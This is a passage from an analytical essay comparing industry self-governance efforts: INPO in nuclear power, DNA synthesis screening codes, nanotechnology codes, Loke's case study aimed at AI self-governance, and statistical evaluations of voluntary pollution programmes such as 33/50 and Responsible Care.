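The most famous example of INPO's influence depended on this arrangement. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, stern letters and a private meeting with the company's executives, but the problems continued. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order. The company submitted a plan for reopening, but an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

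Taylor and Wolak leave out the shutdown, which makes INPO look stronger than it was. Philadelphia Electric resisted its peers for more than two years and gave way only when it needed the government's permission to reopen. But INPO's panel did turn a dispute about one plant into a judgement on the company's management, which the NRC might not have done alone.

### Evidence that INPO made reactors safer

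American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1970s they produced less than half the electricity they could have produced by running non-stop, and by 2010 they produced about 91 percent. But this figure measures output, and a plant could raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

Unplanned shutdowns are a better guide to safety, because most begin with a sudden automatic halt that strains the equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied how long plants ran before an unplanned shutdown and found that the risk of one fell after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak add that it fell most at the plants that had been worst. INPO's own index of plant performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

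It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility belongs to it, leaving no non-members to compare, and because the government changed its behaviour at the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden, permanent increase in the intensity of NRC regulation, and David and colleagues refer to safety efforts led by the NRC.

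Later improvements have other possible causes. Mergers cut the number of plant operators from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012, so experienced firms ran more of the plants. About half of the reactors also passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sell power on the open market. Taylor and Wolak worried that high electricity prices would tempt these companies to keep running a plant they should shut down. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales.

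INPO probably contributed, given how closely it inspects plants and how seriously chief executives take its grades. Nobody has managed to measure its share.

The system also missed a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the top of the reactor vessel. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since 1979. The NRC had concluded in 1994 that INPO's work at Davis-Besse complemented its own safety work, though NRC supervisors had not consistently reviewed INPO's reports as they were supposed to. Having two sets of inspectors protects a plant less if each takes reassurance from the other's work.

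After the discovery, INPO warned utilities in a confidential report that the owner had put production ahead of safety and that others might be doing the same. The public learned of this because someone leaked the report to *The New York Times*, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

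In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for existing and new reactors, aiming to remove requirements it considers outdated and allow more flexibility (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). If the rules become much looser, utilities will have less reason to fear the NRC when they disagree with INPO, which may make it clearer how much INPO's authority depended on the agency.

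### Why the utilities cooperated

Salience is the best-supported of the five conditions in this case. The utilities had known for years that reactors could fail, but they founded INPO only after one did, nine months later. The role of the threat of government action is less clear. INPO did not preempt federal regulation, which grew stricter anyway. The utilities may have hoped to avoid still harsher rules, but they also feared losing nuclear power altogether, which gave them a reason to act even if they expected no new regulation.

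The industry was small enough for its chief executives to meet in one room, though it was less concentrated in 1979 than it later became. I suspect the lack of competition between utilities mattered more. Most had a regional monopoly at the time, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. The oil spill commission expected this kind of cooperation to be harder in the oil industry, where companies use many different technologies and guard their designs from rivals.

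Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited gives utilities a strong reason to remain in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and follow its advice. Scientists played little part in founding or running INPO. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and his standing came from operating reactors rather than research. The founders considered putting outsiders on the board to make INPO more independent, but chose industry executives because they thought utilities would not accept anyone else's authority.

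### Two codes for screening DNA orders

Synthetic biologists meeting in Berkeley in 2006 declined to boycott suppliers that did not screen their orders. Some suppliers then wrote their own rules. They were well placed to notice a dangerous project because synthetic biology encourages laboratories to buy DNA rather than make it. Oye (2012), in *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks*, describes how synthetic biologists use standard parts to make outsourcing easier and to reduce the skill needed for advanced work.

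DNA synthesis companies that screen orders check both the customer and the requested sequence. A match with a dangerous organism or toxin does not prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers also need such DNA, so an expert has to spend time reviewing doubtful orders.

The rival codes at first differed over whether to pay for that expert. In 2008 the International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly small German companies, began drafting a code that required human review. In mid-2009, two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed a faster, cheaper method in which a computer used a fixed list. The smaller companies adopted their code that November. About two weeks later, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other large companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also included human review.

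The consortium's five founders said they had about 80 percent of the world market, while Loke attributes the same share to four companies. By either count, the market was concentrated enough for a handful of executives to agree on rules covering most of it.

In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance on screening. Loke calls it weaker than either private code and finds this strange. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* agrees that the private standards went significantly further. The two assessments are not independent, since Loke relied heavily on Maurer's work and Maurer co-wrote the other paper. The main difference was that the guidance focused on a government list of regulated organisms and toxins, while the companies had staff consider a wider range of matches.

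The companies could have saved money by relaxing their codes to the official level but did not, which suggests that they wanted to do more than satisfy the government. Officials still influenced them. Kuiken (2012) listed several reasons why voluntary screening was continuing: the industry was concentrated, screening cost little and drove away few customers, and the companies hoped to reduce demands for compulsory rules. They also treated the guidance almost as law, because ignoring it would weaken a company's position if someone sued. These reasons explain why companies met the official standard, but not why they exceeded it.

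### Large customers or idealistic executives

The stricter codes may exist because drug companies, which feared a backlash against their own research, demanded them. Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review that private standards seem to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins. Such a supplier still has to pay for its machines and staff if a large customer leaves, and a small loss of sales can wipe out its profit.

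This fits the DNA industry reasonably well. It would also explain why the large suppliers gave up their cheaper proposal so quickly, regardless of what their executives believed. By mid-2009 some suppliers had already committed to human review, so no supplier could easily tell a customer it was unaffordable.

Von Engelhardt and Maurer credit the drug companies, and in the same paper they also say that "idealistic executives" clearly drove the effort. As evidence, they cite small companies' consistent requests for higher standards. They expect the heads of small companies to follow their convictions more often because screening costs grow faster with a company's sales than its chief executive's pay does.

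Small companies could also have had a selfish reason. In the paper's model, newcomers favour strict standards because these make it easier to enter the market. Both explanations therefore predict that the small German companies would want the stricter code, so we can't tell from their support which is right. A small company might also have wanted to impress the drug companies by acting responsibly.

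The two explanations are more convincing if each applies to a different stage. Conviction could plausibly explain why the small companies started writing a code a year before a rival code existed. It doesn't explain well why the large suppliers accepted human review in late 2009 after proposing to do without it. Pressure from customers could explain that change, but so could criticism in the scientific press or the knowledge that official guidance was coming.

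The question would be easier to settle with purchasing contracts or letters in which drug companies made their orders conditional on screening. The published case rests mostly on Maurer, who had proposed the 2006 boycott and later co-wrote work on screening with people from the companies behind the stricter code. He knew the participants well but was not neutral.

The other conditions were present to varying degrees. The anthrax letters and the newspaper's purchase of smallpox DNA had made the risk easier to imagine, although nobody had used synthetic DNA in an attack. American officials were openly considering what to ask of suppliers. Eminent scientists seem to have mattered less than at Asilomar, since company executives and technical staff wrote the codes.

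### DNA screening in 2026

Kuiken warned in 2012 that the DNA synthesis industry was concentrated only "for now". New suppliers were appearing in China and India, and some customers wanted small machines to make DNA themselves. He added that controls give some buyers a reason to stop relying on the companies that apply them. Much of this has happened. The consortium has grown from five members to several dozen, but many suppliers remain outside it, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines. DNA has also become far cheaper while an expert's time has not, so human review makes up a larger share of an order's price.

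Tests of suppliers' screening have been discouraging. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that widely used screening software had missed many hazardous sequences. The developers had by then improved the software so that it missed fewer, but it still missed some. These tests do not measure how often anyone with bad intentions has placed an order.

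Governments have moved towards compulsory screening but have not fully adopted it. In 2024 the White House told federal agencies to require the scientists they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The government was acting as an anchor firm, as it did when the NIH attached safety rules to its grants in 1976. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rules to make screening compulsory. At the start of 2026, American law still did not require every supplier to screen. Senators from both parties then introduced a bill that would do so.

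The companies' voluntary codes were the main protection for about fifteen years and gave officials a working method to copy, but they did not stop legislators from eventually intervening. Large suppliers now have a reason to welcome a law, because a competitor that skips screening can charge less.

### Nanotechnology between 2004 and 2007

Nanotechnology uses materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals, because some might be toxic. The insurer Swiss Re warned the same year that the industry lacked the experience to estimate future claims.

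Several companies and organisations then tried to write rules. The chemical company BASF published a code for its own work in 2004. DuPont and the campaigning group Environmental Defense spent two years developing a six-step procedure for judging a new material's risks and published it in June 2007. The Royal Society, an investment firm and a British trade association began work on a "Responsible Nano Code" in late 2006. The code set out seven principles for company boards but provided no inspections or penalties.

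These efforts produced documents and probably improved some practices at the companies that wrote them, but they created nothing like INPO or the DNA consortium. A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected the draft DuPont procedure because it wanted regulation. Government programmes that only asked companies for information also did badly. A British scheme received 13 submissions in two years, and the EPA estimated that its own programme had received information on only about a tenth of the nanomaterials on sale.

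Loke attributes the failure to low salience, and there had indeed been no disaster. The closest was in March 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. A more serious warning came in 2008, after the first round of codes was finished, when scientists reported that long carbon nanotubes affected mice much as asbestos does.

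Besides lacking a vivid danger, nanotechnology had no single industry whose executives could meet, because companies use it in sunscreen, tyres, electronics and many other products. A scandal over face cream would not obviously hurt a maker of computer chips. Officials were themselves offering voluntary programmes, which made a strict law seem unlikely. Insurers expressed concern but, unlike NEIL, did not require companies to join a scheme to get cover.

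The evidence on large customers is less clear. Von Engelhardt and Maurer list nanotechnology among the industries where large firms demanded standards from their suppliers, but they add that buyers in such technical fields may leave the choice of standard entirely to the supplier. If so, the customers could insist on precautions but did not know which to ask for.

But eminent scientists supported these efforts from the start. The Royal Society's name gave the British code as much scientific authority as a code could have, but companies still had little reason to follow it.

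## What comparing the cases can show

Comparing cases can correct impressions drawn from a single case. Eminent scientists backed the nanotechnology codes, which achieved little, and played a smaller part in the DNA screening codes, which companies followed for years. Someone who knew only about the biologists' moratorium of 1974 would have expected the opposite. The five conditions come from a comparison that Loke published in April 2021.

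### How Loke chose the cases

Loke wanted to know whether AI developers were likely to govern themselves. Loke did the work during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe risks from AI. Loke found 20 leads through internet searches, the literature and colleagues, and also posted questions on two online forums, which got few answers. Loke spent one to two hours on each lead and rated it high (5), moderate (3) or low (1) on three criteria: whether private actors took the lead, whether they were addressing harm to third parties, and whether the effort concerned a technology.

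The overall score was a weighted average in which harm to third parties counted half as much as each of the other two criteria. A private agreement about technology that protected nobody outside the industry could therefore score (2×5 + 2×5 + 1×1) / 5, or 4.2. A private effort against a serious public danger unrelated to technology would score only 3.4. These weights suit a search for cases that look like AI research, but they give little weight to harm to third parties, which is what makes restraint hard.

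Loke also planned to rate how far the actors' interests conflicted and how uncertain the risks and remedies were, but an hour per case was too little to judge either. Leaving out conflicting interests matters because, in the economic models, much depends on who bears the burden of restraint and who would rather leave it to others.

Loke used the scores and some intuition to pick seven efforts that resembled AI development, then dropped one, the making of the American Air Commerce Act, for lack of information. The remaining six were the physicists' secrecy, Asilomar, the biology journals' publication rules, the synthetic biologists' proposals of 2006, the DNA screening codes and the nanotechnology codes. Loke considered the physicists' secrecy and Asilomar the most successful.

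Loke calls the study "unpolished" and its ratings "uncertain and highly subjective". Loke searched for distinct efforts, and so probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually. Loke, who is not a historian, was wary of inferring causes from the order of events and concluded only that the five conditions "seem" to make self-governance more likely. Loke considers none of them decisive, and the most successful efforts had all or almost all of them to a high degree.

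### What six cases can establish

Loke's written discussion describes the cases as follows. A dash marks a combination that it doesn't cover.

| Effort | Outcome | Salient risk | Government threat | Small field | Gatekeepers | Credentialed scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Most successful | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asilomar | Most successful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
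| Biology journals | Low to moderate success | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Synthetic biologists | Unsuccessful | Yes | Yes | – | No | – |
| DNA suppliers | Agreed on standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nanotechnology | Unsuccessful | Little | – | – | – | – |

The threat of government action fits the outcomes worst, since it was absent from one of the two clear successes and present in a failure. Salience and gatekeepers fit better, but each contrast depends on a single failed effort. Loke describes successes that had small fields and credentialed scientists but no failure that lacked them, so comparing the cases can't test these two conditions.

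Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. There are 15 ways to choose two cases out of six, so a condition that was present in exactly two cases and had no influence would still have a 1 in 15 chance (about 7 percent) of matching the two successes. That figure applies to one condition chosen in advance. With five unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly by luck is 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29 percent. With ten it is about 50 percent, and anyone who reads six histories looking for common features will consider many conditions.

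Salience matches the outcomes much less closely. Only one effort clearly lacked it, and that effort failed. But four of the six efforts were not clear successes, so if an irrelevant condition were missing from just one effort, there would be a two-thirds chance that the effort was one of those four.

Comparing cases also can't show which conditions mattered if the conditions always occur together. Even if all five had been present in the two successes and absent everywhere else, 31 explanations would fit equally well: five that credit a single condition and 26 that credit a combination. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which one condition is present without the others.

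One reader suggested converting the ratings to numbers and testing whether they rise and fall with the level of success. Grading would provide more information from six cases. If two efforts succeeded, two did moderately well and two failed, a condition graded in the same way would match all six by chance once in 90 times. But raters who know that an effort succeeded may well remember the danger as more vivid or the supporters as more eminent, so the ratings would need to come from people who didn't know the outcomes. More cases would also help. De Clercq (2002) edited a comparison of twelve negotiated environmental agreements in Europe, and if six of the twelve had succeeded, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 924 times.

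### Missing cases and late supporters

Loke asked what makes self-governance efforts more likely to occur, but all six efforts on the list did occur. Because the list leaves out fields where nobody proposed one, comparing the six can at best suggest why some went further than others.

Relying on well-known cases can also make a pattern appear where none exists. Suppose scientists attempt 40 agreements, 20 after a frightening event and 20 without one, and half of each group succeed. Historians write about all ten successes that followed a frightening event, one of the ten that didn't, and two of the ten failures in each group. A researcher who relies on their books will find that 10 of 12 efforts succeeded after a frightening event, compared with 1 of 3 without one, although the event made no difference. Loke's two clear successes were already well known, and other researchers interested in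 AI had studied both in detail.

Four of the six cases come from biology, and three of those followed the same anthrax attacks. Some cases also involved the same people, such as Maurer, who helped to organise both the 2006 proposals and the German DNA code. Because of this overlap, the six cases provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

Support may also be a result of success. Maurer describes how, in 1999, the geneticist Dick Cotton asked him to help about 600 biologists negotiate with industry over a shared database of mutations. Opponents criticised the project until they realised at one meeting that it might succeed without them, and within an afternoon everyone wanted to help. Someone who later saw the list of supporters could easily have concluded that broad support had made the project promising, but the dates on which people joined would show that the opponents came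 in after it already looked promising.

In some of Loke's cases, gatekeepers' support is hard to separate from the outcome. On Loke's account, the physicists' campaign succeeded after the National Academy of Sciences and the journals set up a system for withholding papers, but setting up that system was itself the campaign's success. When biology journals agreed on rules for their own papers, they were both the gatekeepers and the group behind the effort.

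A fair test would also set the boundary of a field before looking at the result, for example by counting the groups that could do the restricted work within a year. Otherwise, knowing the result could influence whether the field is judged small. Physics in 1939 was small if one counts the two laboratories doing the crucial neutron experiments, and much larger if one counts everyone who could have repeated them.

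Efforts outside Loke's six are a somewhat better test, because Loke did not use them to make the list. The NeurIPS conference introduced impact statements in a large field when no law was expected, and American utilities founded INPO with little help from scientists. So a threat, a small field and scientific endorsement are not necessary for an effort to start. But we know of both efforts because they started, so they can't show how often people do nothing when all five conditions are present.

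### Present harms and distant dangers

Loke's main recommendation was to connect present problems with AI, such as threats to privacy and biased algorithms, to long-term dangers. Loke also suggested identifying in advance the events that might serve as "fire alarms", so that people would be ready to act on them.

One reader objected that the cases show only that salience matters, not that present harms are the best way to raise it. Advocates could instead try to make people care about the extreme risks directly. The same history might favour talking about catastrophe, because the dangers in the nuclear and biological cases were violent and dramatic, and privacy violations usually are not. Another reader thought that connecting present and long-term problems was useful when they are similar, but that strained connections would put off people who noticed the differences, and might lead others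 to neglect long-term problems with no present counterpart.

Loke could reply that leading physicists dismissed Szilard's abstract warning in 1935 and took the danger seriously only after experiments and a war had made it concrete. A present harm can likewise make a distant one concrete if both have the same cause. For example, a parole board has a problem today if it uses a system whose decisions nobody can explain, and the operators of a far more powerful system would have the same problem.

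I find this reply convincing for harms that share a cause, but it doesn't justify the general recommendation. The warning about mirror bacteria persuaded scientists without any accident or alarming experiment, so argument can sometimes be enough. Starting from the nearer danger could also make the rules too narrow. The Asilomar rules covered laboratory escapes but not biological warfare, and people who come to an agreement because of biased algorithms may similarly write rules only about biased algorithms.

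### Other comparisons

Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* (2017) covers many more industries, including food, coffee, fisheries and timber. Loke drew heavily on it, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Maurer took part in some of these efforts and acknowledges that this could make his account subjective, but he says his arguments do not depend on his own testimony.

That testimony suggests that a group also needs a way to proceed when a few people object, a condition missing from Loke's list. The mutations project failed after three of its eighty-odd members protested that a planned vote was "unethical" and would "split the community". The majority went home without voting. In 2006, by Maurer's account, a single dissenter blocked almost two hundred synthetic biologists. Loke attributes that failure to a lack of gatekeepers, but a group that won't outvote one person could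 fail even with the journals' support.

Large customers solve this problem in industry because they can refuse to buy from a dissenter. Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review that no private initiative of this sort would have been possible without a way to overrule dissenters. His best example is the DNA suppliers. Companies that had bitterly opposed private standards reversed themselves after one customer, the drug maker AstraZeneca, began praising self-regulation. This sequence supports the view that AstraZeneca influenced them, although praise is weaker evidence of customer pressure than a cancelled order would be.

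Maurer treats compliance as a separate problem, using a model by the economist Carl Shapiro. In the model, customers pay extra for goods made to a high standard, and a firm can profit by pretending to follow the standard until someone finds out. Firms stay honest if customers detect cheating immediately, or if the extra income they would lose is worth more than the one-time gain. For example, if honesty brings a firm an extra 2 a year after costs and it discounts future income at 10 percent a year, its reputation is worth about 20, and it will cheat only if it gains more than that. Maurer adds that enforcement is more reliable when a violation would hurt the enforcers' own businesses. This is a reason to expect more reliable enforcement from a large customer than from a trade association, however the agreement started.

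Political scientists have given more weight to the state. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had preempted legislation, officials had little control over how firms carried them out. The two industries later performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to market incentives. They agree with Loke about how such efforts start and with Maurer about what keeps them going.

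Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes a case in which a threat did the opposite. Standard shipping containers do not fit European pallets well, so by the mid-1990s European transport firms were using many incompatible containers of their own. A group of companies that combined road and rail transport worked on a common design, and in May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on one that could hold up to 33 pallets instead of 25. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official standard and hinted that it might later require firms to use it.

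Firms that had ignored the discussions now had a reason to join them. Canal operators complained that the new containers would not fit their barges efficiently, and deep-sea shippers wanted a narrower design. The standards committee never voted because the proposal no longer had majority support. Opponents also lobbied the European Parliament and the member states' governments, whose consent the Commission needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2008.

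Meyer concludes that private rule-making works best in a small group whose members want compatible things, and that a threat of law can destroy such a group by bringing everyone else into it. If so, two of Loke's conditions can work against each other. Meyer also points out that some firms welcome a law that would hurt their competitors, whereas the usual theory assumes that firms want to avoid legislation.

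A container standard differs from a safety rule because firms that use it gain from compatibility, and they mainly dispute whose design to adopt. The original group had also gone six years without completing its standard when the Commission intervened, so it might have failed anyway. But the mechanism could easily apply to safety, because companies that would ignore a voluntary code have good reason to fight over its wording if they expect it to become law.

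Delmas and Terlaak, in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, help explain why threats produce such different results. They compared pollution agreements between firms and regulators in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and found that the parties carried them out where regulators could credibly commit to the agreed aims. Regulators were less credible where power was divided and many groups had access to policymaking. The Commission faced both difficulties. Firms believed it wanted to impose a standard, but it could not guarantee which standard Parliament and the governments would accept.

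## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

Case comparisons cover six efforts, or perhaps a dozen, but researchers who study pollution can compare thousands of factories, because a 1986 American law made manufacturers report their annual releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The EPA has published these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory since June 1989. Many of the releases had no legal limit, so companies that cut them often did so without being legally required to.

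### Toxic releases and the threat of regulation

Maxwell and colleagues used the inventory to test the main prediction of their model, that firms clean up more when they face a greater threat of regulation. They tracked releases of 17 toxic chemicals in each American state from 1987 to 1992, when the national total fell by 40 percent. They divided each state's releases by the value of the goods its manufacturers shipped, because some states have far more industry than others.

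Nobody can observe a threat of regulation directly, so Maxwell and colleagues instead used each state's membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States averaged 2.2 members per thousand residents and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. Members care about the environment and already have an organisation, so they can campaign for a law more easily than people who would first have to organise.

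A simple comparison of conservation group membership with pollution could get the causation backwards. A polluted river might prompt people to join a group, which would make membership look useless. Or people who dislike pollution might move to clean states, which would make membership look more effective than it is. Maxwell and colleagues dealt with this by using two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, such as the share of graduates and the Republican vote in 1988, and then compared releases with the predicted membership instead of the actual figure. A factory's emissions presumably don't change how many residents have degrees, so the prediction should leave out any membership that pollution encouraged or drove away.

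One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a fall of 0.018 in the ratio of releases to shipments, or about 5 percent of the average ratio. This is a modest effect, equal to roughly half a year of the national trend, in which the ratio fell by 0.033 a year. The estimate is just over twice its standard error, so it barely passes the usual test for ruling out chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Maxwell and colleagues treated each state's six years of data as independent observations, although a state that is clean one year is usually clean the next.

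Maxwell and colleagues also looked at how much each state improved over the whole period. Dirtier states cut more, as one would expect if they could do so more cheaply, and so did states with more conservation members. Montana was the only state whose ratio did not fall. They suspect that its residents still found it too hard to organise after a copper company had dominated the state for decades. That explanation fits their model, but they chose it after seeing the data, and a few large plants could explain the result in such a small state.

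Conservation membership measures public pressure reasonably well but the threat of a law only roughly, because members can boycott a company, sue it or embarrass its managers without involving legislators. Predicting membership from education and voting also works only if these affect releases solely through pressure on firms. States with many graduates might have more electronics factories and fewer smelters, and the study counted both industries in the same total. In the model, firms may give up voluntary cuts when campaigning becomes too easy, but the statistical test fits a straight line, so it cannot detect this reversal.

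Some of the cuts were not voluntary. Maxwell and colleagues describe all 17 chemicals as unregulated, but an international treaty and American law were phasing out two of them, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, because they damage the ozone layer. The 40 percent fall therefore overstates how much firms cut voluntarily. The phase-out does not explain why some states cut more than others, since it was national.

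### Publicity and the 33/50 programme

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The agency's 33/50 programme offered members favourable publicity and some technical help. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for joining and missing the targets.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme worked partly as a warning that rules might follow. But the 42 percent figure covers companies that never joined as well as members, and it includes the two chemicals that governments were phasing out. Releases had also been falling before the programme began, and because the targets were measured from 1988, companies could count cuts they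 had made before they heard of it.

Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) compared members with non-members in the chemical industry. It found that firms joined both for public recognition and because they expected compulsory rules, and that members cut their releases significantly more from 1991 to 1993. Vidovic and Khanna's *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007) instead attributed the decline to a trend already under way. The disagreement is about what members would have done if they had stayed out, which no one can observe. For example, a company that already plans to replace an old solvent has good reason to join for the publicity.

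The effects of publicity and the threat of regulation are hard to separate in this period because the inventory increased both. Maxwell and colleagues cite research by Konar and Cohen, who found that the firms whose shares fell most when the EPA first published the data later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors may have expected new rules, lawsuits or lost customers, and the fall in share price does not show which. The differences between states are slightly better evidence for the threat of regulation, because residents of every state got the same kind of data at the same time. Even so, a state with many members of conservation groups has more people ready to read the data and shame a local factory. Separating the two effects would require places where the chance of a law changed but the publicity did not.

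### How Responsible Care began

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the most closely studied example of an industry writing its own safety rules. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that investors then marked down the shares of other chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

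The American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care only in October 1989, almost five years after Bhopal, whereas the nuclear utilities founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. By 1989 the chemical companies had a more immediate reason to act. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, report that the association drew up its programme around the time Congress was considering amendments to the Clean Air Act, and that the programme closely resembled the accident-prevention rules Congress eventually passed. The delay suggests that the disaster alone was not enough to make the companies act, though it probably helped put accident prevention on Congress's agenda.

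Jennifer Nash looked at American trade associations more widely and found that they had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Her comparison is unusually helpful for understanding how such efforts start because it includes associations that never wrote a code, but it cannot separate the effect of public fear from the effect of the regulation that fear makes likely.

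Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and using less office paper might be enough to comply. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

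### Members and non-members of Responsible Care

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Raw tonnage would have been misleading because bigger plants release more and some chemicals are much more dangerous than others. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted the normal releases that year for a plant of a given size and industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual releases and this prediction, and a company's score was the average for its plants.

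Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had well-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known a name was by asking business students whether they recognised it. All three kinds of company had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join, as were companies in dirtier lines of business. Lenox suspects that some of them wanted legal protection, since a company facing a lawsuit can point to its membership as evidence that it took normal care.

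Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that careless companies were less likely to join where the association was willing to expel members. A programme that cannot expel such companies does little to discourage them from joining, and it gives them the same badge as every other member.

King and Lenox then measured how much each company's score improved from year to year. A negative figure in the table means members improved more slowly than comparable non-members.

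| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Between plants | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Within the same company as it joined or left | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Within the same plant as its owner joined or left | −0.009 | 0.021 |

The first two estimates are large relative to their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Over six years, a yearly gap of 0.045 would add up to about a third of the typical spread between companies' scores. The other two comparisons remove any permanent difference between companies, such as unusual equipment, but they rely on the few companies that joined late or left early, so they are too imprecise to show harm. King and Lenox therefore concluded that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions, and they made the stronger claim, that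 members did worse, with some caution.

Non-members also improved more than members relative to the years before the programme. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped to clean up the companies outside it, because campaigners turned their attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit, although members still did little to earn their better reputation.

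Members' slow progress could have other explanations. They may have reported their releases more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have already made the easy cuts, so that further ones would have cost more. The codes also covered areas other than toxic releases, such as worker safety and emergency planning, where members may have improved more. But later estimates for American chemical plants showed no advantage for members either. In several versions of the analysis, member plants' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and output, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to that of other plants.

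The programme seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others once Responsible Care existed, and King writes for the Tuck School of Business that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern. Investors responded this way although members were cutting their emissions no faster than non-members. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what people believe, without reducing pollution.

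The industry later tightened the rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes that the association also changed the programme's leadership and created a way to discipline members. In 2005 he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is encouraging for the view that a programme needs inspections and penalties, but King credits the reform he describes to his own study, and nobody assigned the new rules to some companies and not others.

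### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. Researchers have used the policy to study what happens after an individual company promises to regulate itself. Companies were more likely to report violations if inspectors had visited them recently. They usually reported minor violations, such as paperwork mistakes, which suggests that many did not report more serious ones.

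*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through.

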